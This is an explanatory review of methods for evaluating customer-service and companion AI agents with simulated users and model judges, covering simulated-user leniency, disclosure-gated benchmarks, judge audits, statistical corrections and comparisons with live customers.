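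The accept rates in this example are invented, but the Arena data support the mechanism. SimulatorArena's rating of the conversation was 1.02 points higher with approving users than with normal ones, while its rating of the finished document rose by only 0.15, which could be chance. Approval seems to have raised the rating much more than it improved the work. Users who favoured one agent raised that agent's conversation rating by 0.38 points, and permanently dissatisfied users lowered the conversation rating by 0.67. These figures show that the user's attitude can influence a judge, but they don't give false-accept rates, because the study had no independent record of which tasks had succeeded.

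This experiment required approving users to keep talking, so it did not test what happens when approval ends the conversation. Early stopping, tested separately, raised the conversation rating by 0.28 points and the document rating by 0.32. Kantharuban and Mueller print a retail conversation with both faults. The simulated user said yes to a change and ended the chat in the same message, as in Barres and colleagues' example. A database check would record a failure, but the Arena satisfaction formula would add a point for the ending and probably another for the yes.

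Some benchmarks score agents without using the simulated user's approval. Wu and colleagues score the final state of the code against a fixed rubric, and *SWE-INTERACT* (2026) uses the original task's verifier. *Claw-Eval* (2026) checks tool calls and service logs for safety violations. This check caught 12 violations that a model judge without those logs had missed, and human reviewers confirmed all 12.

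An outcome check stops approval from counting as success, but it can't restore the correction a real user would have requested. In the example, it would lower the reported score from 87.5 to 50 per cent, still 10 points from the human baseline.

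## Companion agents: scores before and after the simulated user withholds information

Simulated users often cooperate too much, even without being told to. One likely reason is that developers train most language models to be helpful assistants, and they stay helpful when they play the customer. Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector*, call this *assistant bias*. Real users get confused, lose trust in the agent and leave. A simulated user with assistant bias keeps working towards the goal, so the agent can succeed in conversations that a real person would have abandoned.

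### The "user" direction inside a model

Jeong and colleagues looked for this bias in a model's *activations*, the lists of numbers it computes while processing text. They took 720 real conversations between people and chatbots and had Qwen 3.5 9B, a small open model, write about each one twice, once from the user's point of view and once from the assistant's. Both texts concern the same conversation, so subtracting one activation from the other removes most of the topic and leaves the difference between the roles:

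$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{d}\left(h_{d,\text{user}} - h_{d,\text{assistant}}\right)$$

Here *h* is the activation at the start of each text and *N* is the number of conversations. The average difference, *v*, is the "user" direction. It points slightly away from most traits typical of an assistant, such as being accommodating or cooperative. *Steering* adds a multiple of *v* to the activations while the model writes, which pushes the model towards the user's role.

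Steering had a large effect on style. The researchers gave the model a goal, such as assembling flat-pack furniture, and had it write a request to an assistant. A model judge rated how much the requests resembled those of real users, from 1 to 5. At one of the model's most responsive layers, the strongest steering raised the average rating from 1.51 to 3.76, and steering in the opposite direction lowered it to 1.05.

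The effect on behaviour was less consistent. The researchers also had the model play a struggling student in SimulatorArena's mathematics tutoring and counted how many of its messages showed four behaviours:

| Share of the student's messages (per cent) | People | No steering | Strongest steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misunderstanding | 21.5 | 3.6 | 18.9 |
| Doubt | 33.7 | 39.4 | 57.2 |
| Mistakes | 9.7 | 12.7 | 24.7 |
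| Clarification questions | 37.1 | 75.1 | 73.2 |

Without steering, the simulated student almost never misunderstood the tutor. This may help explain why SimulatorArena's basic simulated students, played by another model, reached the right answer about 10 percentage points more often than people did. Steering raised the rate of misunderstandings to a nearly realistic level, but it also made the student far too doubtful and error-prone.

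Steering had a similar side effect on the model's predictions of when users would give up. The model read 735 real conversations, each eight exchanges long, and predicted after every reply whether the user would leave. It predicted a departure in 67 per cent of conversations with the strongest steering, compared with 48 per cent without steering. But it predicted the right moment in 4.4 per cent of conversations in both cases, so all the additional predictions were too early.

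Describing a particular person worked better than steering. In the tutoring test, steering raised similarity to the real students from 2.61 to 2.73 out of 5, while a detailed profile and a message length taken from the real student raised it to 3.50. Combining strong steering with a profile of the person's writing lowered similarity, probably because steering towards users in general obscures what is distinctive about one person.

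The model also drifted out of the user's role. In 100 conversations of 20 to 40 messages, its activation along the user direction weakened as the conversation went on, with all four prompts. In the tutoring test, stronger activation correlated with more human-like messages (0.43, or 0.31 after adjusting for length). A simulated user may therefore become more like an assistant late in a conversation, when a real customer would have lost patience with an agent's mistakes. These experiments measured the simulated user's behaviour but not its effect on an agent's success rate.

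A better assistant is not necessarily a better simulated user. GPT-5.4 is far more capable than the small Qwen model, but it predicted that users would leave in only 26 per cent of the conversations and picked the right moment slightly less often. Zhou, Sun and colleagues found a similar pattern across their 31 simulated users. Naous and colleagues instead trained models on real users' conversations. *Disclosure-Gated User Simulation for Companion-Agent Evaluation* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that the choice of simulated user in that work changed a strong assistant's score by 17.2 percentage points.

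### A user who has to be won over

*Companion agents* are chatbots that people talk to for company and emotional support. If the simulated user answers every question, an agent can score well by asking many of them, even if a real person would not want to confide in it. Liu, He and colleagues therefore specify a *disclosure gate*, a set of rules under which the simulated user shares personal information only when the agent's behaviour has earned it.

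Each simulated user has a list of things it might say, sorted into facts, feelings and deep vulnerabilities. The gate's state is a number from 0 to 4 that the agent cannot see. At 0 or 1 the user shares only facts, at 2 or 3 it may also share feelings, and at 4 it may share anything. Each reply from the agent can change the state:

| The agent's reply | Effect on the state |
|---|---|
| Accurately names what the user feels | Rises to 2 if it was lower |
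| Keeps listening without judging or pushing an agenda | Rises to 3, but only from 2 |
| Stays with a painful disclosure without avoiding it or lecturing | Rises to 4, but only from 3 |
| Maintains the existing warmth, or rushes to give advice | No change |
| Is bland or generic | Falls to 1 if it was higher |
| Judges, lectures or touches a sore point | Falls by 1, and the user becomes guarded |

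In the paper's worked example, a woman complains that her parents keep pressing her to meet matchmaking prospects. She does not say at first that she would like a partner, that she is not over the man who left her, or that she fears nobody will ever truly want her. It upsets her to be told that she is no longer young or to have someone take her parents' side.

The state starts at 0. If the agent replies that constant pressure is wearing and that she must feel pushed along, the state rises to 2, and she may admit that she wants company. If the agent keeps listening, the state reaches 3 and the old relationship comes up. If the agent listens to that too, the state reaches 4 and she may voice her deepest fear, though the list marks it as something she may never say. If the agent instead begins by arguing that her parents mean well, the state stays at 0 and she hides her wish for company behind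 a joke.

Practical questions count as bland replies, so an agent that asks nothing else learns only the facts. The rule for bland replies is oddly harsh at state 4, where an empty platitude lowers the state to 1 but telling the woman she is no longer young lowers it only to 3. Liu, He and colleagues wanted to stop agents from earning trust early and then making little effort. They acknowledge that no theory supports this exact rule, and that its failure to penalise bland replies at states 0 and 1 is a defect.

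### How the simulated user learned to withhold

The researchers generated conversations in which the same simulated person met agents that followed different scripts, for instance warm throughout or warm and then hostile. A model classified each of the agent's replies, and a program updated the state and set how much the simulated user could reveal. They then trained a new model on the user's side of about 22,000 such conversations in English. During a test, the trained model has to follow the rules without a program to enforce them. Its prompt contains the person's list and explains what unlocks each item.

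To check how well the model withholds information, the researchers ran each simulated person once with a supportive agent and once with a hostile one. A person scores +1 for sharing feelings with the supportive agent but only facts with the hostile one, −1 for the reverse, and 0 for no difference. The average over 100 people was 0.65 for the English model they chose to release and 0.24 for a smaller untrained model of the same generation. So the trained model usually withholds as intended, but in roughly a third of cases the agent's behaviour doesn't affect whether the simulated person shares feelings.

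GPT-5.3 did about as well with only a prompt, scoring 0.60, but fell to 0.36 when the researchers removed the labels that link each item to a gate. Removing the labels from a trained model's prompt made no detectable difference, which suggests the model had learned the behaviour in training. A Chinese version trained only on real conversations did not learn the behaviour and scored 0.08, probably because those conversations contained few examples of earned trust. Raters judged the companion agent good in only 2.28 per cent of them.

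### The CompanionBench ranking

Liu, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *CompanionBench*, used an earlier, larger version of this simulated user to compare 28 agents. Each agent held 20-turn conversations with 500 simulated people in Chinese and 500 in English. Three judges, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.1, scored the conversations on ten abilities, such as recognising emotions and gently challenging harsh self-criticism. DeepSeek-V4-Pro also labelled each reply's effect on the gate. These are some of the English results:

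| Agent | Rank | Score (1–10) | Replies that earned disclosure (per cent) | Average depth (0–2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1 | 8.27 | 38.9 | 1.31 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2 | 8.24 | 40.7 | 1.24 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3 | 8.21 | 43.3 | 1.28 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 18 | 7.61 | 32.3 | 1.33 |
| GPT-4o | 27 | 5.83 | 12.3 | 1.16 |
| Doubao character model (251128) | 28 | 4.28 | 4.2 | 0.96 |

A depth of 1 means the user shared feelings, and 2 means the user shared deep vulnerabilities. Depth varies little between agents, probably because a single accurate reply is enough to reach depth 1. The score tracks the share of replies that earned disclosure much more closely (rank correlation 0.95, versus 0.33 for depth), although DeepSeek-V4-Pro contributed to both numbers.

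The judges also differed in severity by almost a point. A common precaution against favouritism is to exclude each judge from scoring its own model family. Here, that would have put Claude Opus 4.8 first, because it was the strictest judge and only more lenient ones would have scored it. Liu, Chai and colleagues instead kept all the scores and corrected for severity.

### What changed when another model played the user

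Liu, He and colleagues reran 12 of the agents with 100 English personas and replaced only the simulated user. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was the sole judge in every run. The published ranking already came from a simulated user that withheld information, so the comparison measures the effect of switching to a different one.

| Replacement | Rank correlation with the original | Average change in score |
|---|---|---|
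| Same user, new random seed | 0.986 | – |
| Trained model, 122 billion parameters | 0.993 | +0.03 |
| Same size, trained without gate labels | 0.888 | +0.06 |
| Trained model, 35 billion parameters | 0.853 | +0.02 |
| Same size, trained without gate labels | 0.923 | not tested directly |
| GPT-5.1 with a prompt | 0.972 | +0.52 |

With GPT-5.1 as the simulated user, all 12 agents scored higher, but none moved more than two places in the ranking. This user reached its deepest material up to 93 per cent more often than the original user. If the 0.52-point increase applied to all 28 agents in the published English ranking, the number scoring at least 8 would rise from 5 to 20. The paper doesn't report individual agents' scores with the new users.

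The judge stayed the same, so a change of judge can't explain the 0.52-point difference between the two tests, but this doesn't isolate the behavioural gap. A user who confides more also gives the judge more signs that the agent has earned trust, so DeepSeek-V4-Pro may have scored equally good replies more generously. GPT-5.1 also differs from the original user in ways other than openness. Because both users are simulated, the difference doesn't measure how far either is from real users.

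The evidence that the gate labels affect the ranking is weaker. Leaving them out of training moved some agents by three places at both model sizes, compared with one place when the researchers reran the original simulated user. A single rerun gives only a rough idea of how far agents move by chance. Liu, He and colleagues conclude that the gate is essential to the test, but the larger model trained without the labels still withheld information almost as well (0.60 compared with 0.65), so this comparison did not remove the withholding. At the smaller size, leaving the labels out brought the ranking closer to the published one.

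### Realistic users in customer service and travel

Two other projects made simulated users more difficult on tasks with a definite outcome. *RealUserSim* (2026) extracts 7,275 user profiles from more than 14,000 real conversations between people and chatbots. According to Kantharuban and Mueller, each profile contains demographic details, instructions for behaviour and examples of the person's messages. On τ-bench, with six models playing the user, these profiles lowered task success by an average of 3.2 to 3.5 per cent. The effect is small whether these figures are percentage points or relative changes.

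Wang, Sivaraman and Li (2026), in *CRAB-Bench*, found a much larger effect. Their agents book a trip with two flights, a hotel and an attraction, choosing among about 2,000 options, most of which fail some requirement. Programs, rather than a model judge, check whether the final bookings meet every requirement and match what the agent told the user, so any valid trip can pass. Claude Sonnet 4.6 simulated two kinds of user. One followed the ordinary τ²-bench approach, and the other, called RUSE, could be terse, neutral or impatient and revealed information more gradually.

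| Agent | Success with ordinary user (per cent) | Success with RUSE (per cent) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 75 | 61 | −14 |
| GLM-5 | 64 | 44 | −20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52 | 32 | −20 |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 45 | 20 | −25 |

The agents' ranking did not change, and it barely changed on CompanionBench when GPT-5.1 played the user. Most of the drop in scores came from wrong or missing bookings, while scores on the checks of what the agent told the user changed little. Withholding information lowered scores more than any other user behaviour. Impatient users were less of a problem than their tone suggests, because the agent could learn from their complaints what it had got wrong.

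### Whether a harder user is more realistic

Lower scores are not evidence that a simulated user is realistic. A user who refused to answer any questions would lower every agent's score without resembling a real customer. Personality prompts sharply reduced success in GAUGE, and a persona prompt in the Carnegie Mellon study made the simulated user less like real people. *RealUserSim* gives one reason for such results, which it calls *directive amplification*. Models exaggerate handwritten instructions about behaviour, and different models do so in different ways.

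Liu, He and colleagues tested their Chinese simulated user with five human raters. The raters saw a real conversation and two possible next messages, one from the real person and one from the model. They mistook the model's message for the person's 37.8 per cent of the time; 50 per cent would mean they could not tell the two apart. When they compared whole conversations, they rated the model more human than GPT-5.3 in 68.3 per cent of judgements. But all five raters belonged to the project team, and they did not test the English model, which reproduced the published ranking.

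The researchers also looked for the gate's pattern in 999 real Chinese conversations. People shared deep material more often after the agent had earned it, but how often the agent earned disclosure did not reliably predict how much they eventually revealed. An apparent link between the two largely disappeared when the judge labelled the agent's and the user's messages separately.

Real people may also be less inhibited with an AI than the gate allows, as Liu, He and colleagues acknowledge. If so, a withholding simulated user could make companion agents look worse than they are. In two groups, real people reached the deepest layer in 31 and 37 per cent of conversations, compared with 20 per cent for an earlier Chinese version of the simulated user. The figures for real people are probably too high, because the researchers had selected conversations with deep material to disclose.

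*RealUserSim* has more direct evidence of human-like behaviour. In 600 conversations, its profiles raised the rate at which simulated users matched real ones across five kinds of behaviour from 24.2 to 45.3 per cent, though more than half of the comparisons still didn't match. The profiles also come from general conversations with a chatbot, and someone trying to recover a lost parcel may behave differently.

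Wang and colleagues based RUSE on the four dimensions of behaviour that Zhou, Sun and colleagues had compared between people and models. That comparison supports their choice of behaviours, but doesn't establish how strongly a simulated user should show them. The average drop of 20 points in agents' scores is larger than the 14.2 points that separated real people from the easiest simulated user in the Carnegie Mellon study. The drop may be larger because booking a whole trip depends more on what the user reveals than changing an order does, or because RUSE withholds too much. Having people play the customer in the same trip-booking tasks would show which explanation is right.

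## Estimating the success rate with real users from a simulated score

A company can estimate its agent's success rate with real users even when its simulated users are easier than real ones, as long as it measures the difference. It has to check the judge and the simulated users separately, because an accurate judge is not evidence that the simulated users are realistic.

### How Meta audits its simulated users and judges

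Meta runs agents that answer customers on behalf of merchants. Luo and Gao describe how Meta's test system extracts a customer's requests and answers from an old conversation, then has a language model play that customer in a conversation with a new agent. The simulated customer must raise every original request, one at a time, and add none. It answers a question only if the answer is in the customer's recorded information.

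Before using the simulated customer to score agents, auditors check that it preserves the requests, stays in character and writes messages that make sense. It isn't enough for readers to prefer the simulated conversations, because a natural conversation can still leave out a request. Auditors also rerun an unchanged agent to see whether its scores stay stable. These checks should catch a simulated customer that invents or forgets a request. They could miss one that approves broken work, because approval adds no request and a consistently lenient customer gives stable scores.

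Meta audits the judge on live conversations. The judge and a human reviewer each label a conversation without seeing the other's verdict. If they disagree, a stronger reviewer decides after seeing both labels and the judge's reasoning. Senior annotators audit a sample of these decisions. The main measure is the net detection rate, *a* − *f*, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts carry no information. This rate is the same whether a team counts successes or failures.

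| Audit | Detecting failures caused by the agent | Detecting missing business information |
|---|---|---|
| First | −0.022 | 0.299 |
| Second | 0.22 | 0.45 |
| Third | 0.33 | 0.518 |
| Last | 0.550 | 0.686 |
| Human comparison, last audit | 0.611 | 0.553 |

The judges had been in production for over a year before the first audit, which showed that they detected failures caused by the agent no better than chance. Metrics for the system's individual components had all looked acceptable. Human reviewers working alongside the judges had been making up for the weakness.

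The cause of the later improvement is unclear because the team changed its guidelines, judges, reviewer training and samples over the same period. In a continuous record for one agent, the gains stopped after about four and a half months. Some of the samples may also be small. For one agent, the published percentages are consistent with a set of 78 conversations in which 26 tasks succeeded. The judge alone would have accepted 14 of the 26 successes and 7 of the 52 failures, a net detection rate of 0.40. People and the judge together reached 0.62, but with so few conversations the difference could be due to chance.

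These audits show how the judge performs on conversations with real customers, not simulated ones. Luo and Gao don't compare the agents' success with real customers to their success with simulated ones, and they acknowledge that their evidence doesn't show that simulated customers behave like real ones.

### Correcting the score for the judge's errors

If a team knows its judge's accept rates, it can rearrange the identity for the reported score to recover the true success rate:

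$$p = \frac{\text{reported score} - f}{a - f}$$

In the earlier example where the judge was more lenient in simulation, the reported score was 0.824 and the human baseline was 0.60. With the accept rates from simulated conversations (*a* = 0.95, *f* = 0.50), the correction gives

$$\frac{0.824 - 0.50}{0.95 - 0.50} = 0.72$$

With the false-accept rate from conversations with real users (*f* = 0.30), it gives

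$$\frac{0.824 - 0.30}{0.95 - 0.30} \approx 0.81$$

The first answer is correct for simulated users, but it is still 12 points above the human baseline because correcting for the judge's errors doesn't correct for the simulated users' leniency. The second isn't correct for either kind of user, because it applies accept rates from one kind of conversation to a score from the other.

Lee and colleagues show that this correction still works if the agent succeeds more often in the scored conversations than in the ones people labelled, while several rival methods fail. But the judge must have the same accept rates on both sets, so the labelled conversations should come from the same simulation as the scored ones.

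The correction also magnifies chance errors. If the judge scores *n* conversations with a reported score of *r*, and people have labelled $m_1$ successes and $m_0$ failures to estimate the accept rates, the standard error is approximately

$$\frac{1}{a-f}\sqrt{\frac{r(1-r)}{n} + (1-p)^2\,\frac{f(1-f)}{m_0} + p^2\,\frac{a(1-a)}{m_1}}$$

Suppose the judge scores 1,000 simulated conversations and people label 100 successes and 100 failures. The corrected success rate of 72 per cent then has a standard error of 5.4 percentage points. If the team instead ignored the judge and had people label a random 200 of the 1,000 conversations, the standard error would be 3.2 points.

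Lee and colleagues found the same problem on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. With each of the seven judges they tried, human labels alone gave a more precise estimate than a corrected judge. On another benchmark, *AlpacaEval*, a GPT-4.1-mini judge was accurate enough that the corrected estimate was more precise. For a single score from a mediocre judge, a team should therefore have people check a random sample instead of correcting the judge's score. Correction is more useful when the same labels can be reused for many later scores, but only while the accept rates stay the same. It doesn't work for a judge like Meta's at the first audit, because *a* − *f* was about zero and the formula divides by it.

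### An audit that measures every part

To measure the behavioural gap, the judge's error and the joint term, a team needs conversations with both simulated and real users, and both an automatic and a reference verdict on each one. For the running example, the four success rates are:

| | Automatic verdict (per cent) | Reference verdict (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated users | 82.4 | 72 |
| Real users | 69 | 60 |

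The behavioural gap is the difference between the reference verdicts, 72 − 60 = 12 points. The judge's error with real users is 69 − 60 = 9 points. The joint term is the judge's error in simulation minus its error with real users:

$$(82.4 - 72) - (69 - 60) = 1.4 \text{ points}$$

The audit needs only two sets of conversations, because each conversation gets both verdicts. People have to play the user in the bottom row. People also have to judge the conversations in the right-hand column, unless the team has a rule-based checker already tested against careful human review. Companies usually report the top-left cell, which is the only fully automatic one.

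Reviewers who supply the reference verdicts should see the tool calls and the final database, but not the judge's verdict. Ideally, they shouldn't know which users were simulated, though this is hard to hide. In a study at Nubank by Alcobaça and colleagues, experts who sorted 100 conversations recognised 84 per cent of the real ones and 70 per cent of the simulated ones.

The tasks should be a random sample of what customers ask for. If a team picks tasks by how well the agent did on them in simulation, regression to the mean will distort the comparison, as it probably did in the study by Seshadri and colleagues. The team should remove any task with a wrong or ambiguous answer, then give real and simulated users the same tasks and the same version of the agent.

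Participants should also resemble the customers. Given the 11-point difference between dialect groups in that study, a test with four speakers of Standard American English for every speaker of African American Vernacular English would give a success rate more than 3 points higher than a test with equal numbers of each.

Participants who follow a script may still differ from customers with a real problem. A team could instead review live conversations with its current agent and have simulated users replay the same customers, as Meta's system does. This puts genuine customers in the bottom row. But the simulated user may then know from the start something the customer learned only during the conversation, as happened in the Arena study.

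### How many conversations the audit needs

With 200 independent conversations for each kind of user, the behavioural gap in the example has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.72 \times 0.28}{200} + \frac{0.60 \times 0.40}{200}} \approx 0.047$$

or 4.7 points. The 95 per cent interval for the 12-point gap would therefore run from about 3 to 21 points, which is enough to show that the simulated users are too easy but not by how much.

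For the joint term, count each wrongly accepted failure as +1, each wrongly rejected success as −1 and each correct verdict as 0. The joint term is the average in simulation minus the average with real users. These values have a variance of 0.165 in simulation and 0.142 with real users, so the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.165 + 0.142}{200}} \approx 0.039$$

or 3.9 points, nearly three times the joint term itself. The last column of the table gives the number of conversations with each kind of user that would provide an 80 per cent chance of a 95 per cent interval that excludes zero.

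| Quantity | True value (points) | Standard error with 200 of each | Conversations of each kind needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total inflation | 22.4 | 4.4 | 60 |
| Behavioural gap | 12 | 4.7 | 240 |
| Judge's error with real users | 9 | 2.7 | 140 |
| Joint term | 1.4 | 3.9 | 12,300 |

Detecting a joint term of 1.4 points would take 12,300 human conversations, which few companies could afford, but a term that small hardly matters. Just under 300 conversations of each kind would be enough to detect a term of 10 points. An audit of ordinary size can therefore detect the harmful case in which simulated approval makes the judge far more lenient.

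Repeated runs of the same task provide less information than the independent runs assumed in these figures. In Sierra's published retail results for GPT-4o, the outcomes of two runs of the same task had a correlation of about 0.53. With that correlation, four runs of each of 50 tasks, or 200 runs in total, measure a success rate about as precisely as 77 independent conversations. Giving simulated and real users the same tasks recovers some of the lost precision, because a hard task tends to lower both success rates.

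Extra simulated conversations cost little but improve the estimate only slightly. With 2,000 of them and 200 human conversations, the standard error of the behavioural gap falls from 4.7 to 3.6 points, of which the human sample alone would produce 3.5.

For the version under audit, the bottom-right cell already gives the human baseline, so the company doesn't need the simulation to estimate it. The other cells are useful for later versions. A team could subtract the total inflation of 22.4 points from each new score if the inflation stayed constant, but it usually depends on how good the agent is and what kinds of mistakes it makes. A team should therefore audit at least two versions before relying on this correction.

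### Doubly robust estimation

The people who rate an agent may differ from its customers, or may have seen different conversations. *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2025) adjusts for this with two models. One predicts a human rating from the conversation, the rater's characteristics and the rating given by a language model playing a person with those characteristics. The other gives more weight to rated examples that are rare in the sample but common among customers.

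Suppose a company has checked conversations from a test with real people. Three quarters were simple requests, with a success rate of 90 per cent, and a quarter were complex, with a rate of 50 per cent. The average is 80 per cent. Among its customers, half of the requests are complex, so the true average is 70. The company doesn't know this and estimates it as follows:

1. The prediction model is too lenient and predicts 95 per cent for simple requests and 70 for complex ones. With the customers' mix, the average prediction is 82.5.
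2. In the checked sample, these predictions are 5 points too high for simple requests and 20 points too high for complex ones.
3. The weighting model adjusts the sample to the customers' half-and-half mix, which makes the average error 12.5 points.
4. Subtracting this from 82.5 gives 70, the correct answer.

In symbols, the estimate is

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \hat\mu_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \hat w_j\,(Y_j - \hat\mu_j)$$

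Here $\hat\mu$ is the predicted rating, $Y_j$ is a human rating and $\hat w_j$ is its weight. The first sum covers *N* unrated conversations from the customers and the second covers the *n* rated ones.

The method is *doubly robust* because only one of its two models has to be right. With perfect predictions there is no error to weight, so the estimate is 70 even with bad weights. If the predictions were as lenient as above and the company also left the sample unweighted, the estimate would be 73.75. With real data neither model is perfect, and the confidence intervals are reliable only if the product of the two models' errors shrinks quickly enough as the sample grows. Guerdan and colleagues split the rated sample into parts and train on all but one part at a time, so that the models aren't tested on their own training data.

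The method also assumes that the recorded characteristics capture every relevant difference between the two populations, so that people in both would, on average, give the same rating to cases that look the same in the data. Weighting can't make up for a kind of conversation that is missing from the rated sample.

Guerdan and colleagues tested the method on one artificial dataset and two partly real ones, and varied the differences between raters and customers. The table shows how often a 95 per cent interval contained the true average. RePPI is an earlier method that combines human and model ratings without adjusting for these differences.

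| Method | Artificial (per cent) | PRISM (per cent) | DICES (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of human ratings | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Model ratings alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| RePPI | 56 | 66 | 40 |
| Doubly robust | 100 | 93 | 86 |

The improvement is large, but the tests did not closely match real use. PRISM has 1,000 real conversations, but GPT-5 supplied the "human" ratings. DICES has ratings from real people, 25 for each of 300 conversations, but the intervals' coverage on that dataset fell below 95 per cent. Each example was a single exchange between a person and a chatbot, taken from a longer conversation.

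The calculation would also work for whole conversations, but it can't use simulated conversations to estimate success with real users before release. It needs examples from the target population, rated or not, and no customer has yet talked to the new agent. After release, a company could weight its simulated conversations to resemble live ones. But if no simulated customer closes the chat after mentioning only one of two orders, as the real Nora did, weighting can't make up for the missing case. Praise from an easy simulated user may also look the same in the data as praise from a well-served customer, which would break the assumption that similar cases succeed equally often.

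The method is better suited to two other uses. Before release, it could adjust the results of a human test to match the customers' mix of tasks, ages and languages, although the prediction model would have to work without transcripts. After release, it could estimate the success rate across all live conversations when people have checked only a small, unrepresentative sample.

### Comparisons with live customers

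Several companies have compared offline scores with live results, but no published study appears to have used reference verdicts to measure the same agent's success rates with simulated users and with live customers.

Alcobaça and colleagues came closest. They ran the same model judges on 250 simulated and 1,000 live conversations for each of four deployed versions of Nubank's card-delivery agent. The judges checked five things, including whether the agent mishandled a replacement card or wrote too much.

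| Version | Checks failed in simulation (per cent) | Checks failed live (per cent) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33.1 | 40.8 | −7.7 |
| 2 | 55.6 | 43.7 | +11.9 |
| 3 | 33.8 | 36.3 | −2.5 |
| 4 | 30.3 | 29.7 | +0.6 |

The averages, 38.2 and 37.6 per cent, are almost equal because the errors cancel. The simulation overestimated version 1's success rate and greatly underestimated version 2's, so no single correction would fit both. It did identify the best and worst versions, whereas a simpler simulated customer, GPT-5.6 Sol with a prompt, ranked the best version last.

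This comparison fills only the left-hand column of the audit. The differences combine the behavioural gap with the joint term, and possibly with differences between what live and simulated customers asked for. Simulated customers wrote much more than real ones, with a median of 111 words per conversation compared with 19. Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues (2026), in *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale*, compared the judges' results on four of the five checks with human labels and found accuracies of 73 to 89 per cent.

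Gupta and colleagues also compared offline failure rates with customer satisfaction for successive versions of the agent. The two best versions cut the offline failure rate by 20 to 25 points and raised satisfaction by up to 37 points, while a version that improved little offline barely raised satisfaction. This supports using offline tests to find improvements, but Gupta and colleagues point out that an agent can also raise its satisfaction score by passing difficult customers to human staff.

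Even a careful simulation can miss an improvement that appears with real users. *CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes a customer-service agent for Meituan's food-delivery business. The simulated customer can object to an order being marked as delivered only after the agent or an on-screen card reveals that status. A refund counts only if the agent's action changes the simulated business records.

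Over five updates, the agent's accuracy in this simulation rose only from 93.0 to 94.1 per cent. Compared with the previous agent, which was based on GPT-5.4, its live satisfaction went from 4.6 points lower to 1.7 points higher. A separate inspection of the same simulated conversations found that bad cases fell from 6.42 to 1.97 per cent. The outcome test therefore probably missed faults that the inspection caught, and perhaps ones that customers noticed too.

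With enough live experiments, a company can calibrate its offline scores against live results. Li, Nath and colleagues (2026), in *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions*, did this for a conversational assistant at Meta. They fitted a formula that converts differences in offline scores into predicted differences in live use, then tested it unchanged on 113 comparisons from eight later experiments. The raw score predicted a significant change in the wrong direction 31 times, and the calibrated score never did. But the formula predicted engagement rather than task completion, and the main test used fixed prompts without simulated users. A company could calibrate simulated success rates this way only if it could determine which live tasks had succeeded.

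### Checking a suspiciously high score

The checks that take the least effort come first in this procedure, so a team can stop as soon as it finds a fault serious enough to explain the score.

1. Run an agent that does nothing and one with a deliberate fault. Points for the first show that the test gives credit without any work, as τ-bench does on impossible tasks. A high score for the second shows that the test misses that fault. Passing both checks is no evidence that the test catches subtler errors.

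2. Compare 50 accepted conversations with the tool calls and the final database. This estimates the share of accepted conversations that failed. If none of the 50 failed, the true share is probably below about 6 per cent. Estimating *a* and *f* also requires checking rejected conversations, and neither check shows what real users would have done.

3. Read the simulated user's messages next to its instructions. Look for facts it gave away early, requests it dropped, broken work it approved and conversations it ended too soon. This exposes broken rules, but a simulated user can follow every rule and still be easier than a customer.

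4. Rerun the agent on new tasks if the team chose it from several candidates. A lower score suggests that luck helped it win. A stable score doesn't rule out an agent that benefits from the same weakness in the simulated user or judge on every task.

5. Replace the simulated user, then the judge, one at a time. A large change shows that the score depends on that component, but not which version is right. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Enjoy Your Talk*, replaced the judge on fewer than 50 dialogues. Average ratings for qualities such as empathy fell by 11 to 13 points out of 100, while satisfaction fell by only 1.8. Agreement isn't proof of accuracy either. The team should also check which models it is actually using. Gong and colleagues' rules required the simulated user and the judge to come from different model families, but both were the same Gemini model in the main experiment.

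6. Measure the judge's accept rates on a random sample of simulated conversations and correct the score. This gives the agent's true success rate with simulated users. It leaves the behavioural gap untouched.

7. Have people play the user in the same tasks and complete the two-by-two audit. With about 200 conversations of each kind, this can reveal a behavioural gap or joint term of 10 points or more, though it may miss one of that size. It can't measure small gaps, and scripted participants may not act like customers.

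8. Release the agent to a small share of customers and check the outcome later in the company's records, for instance whether the replacement card was ordered and whether the customer had to get in touch again. This is the most direct measure of success with real users, but it exposes some of them to failures. Satisfaction ratings can't replace these records.
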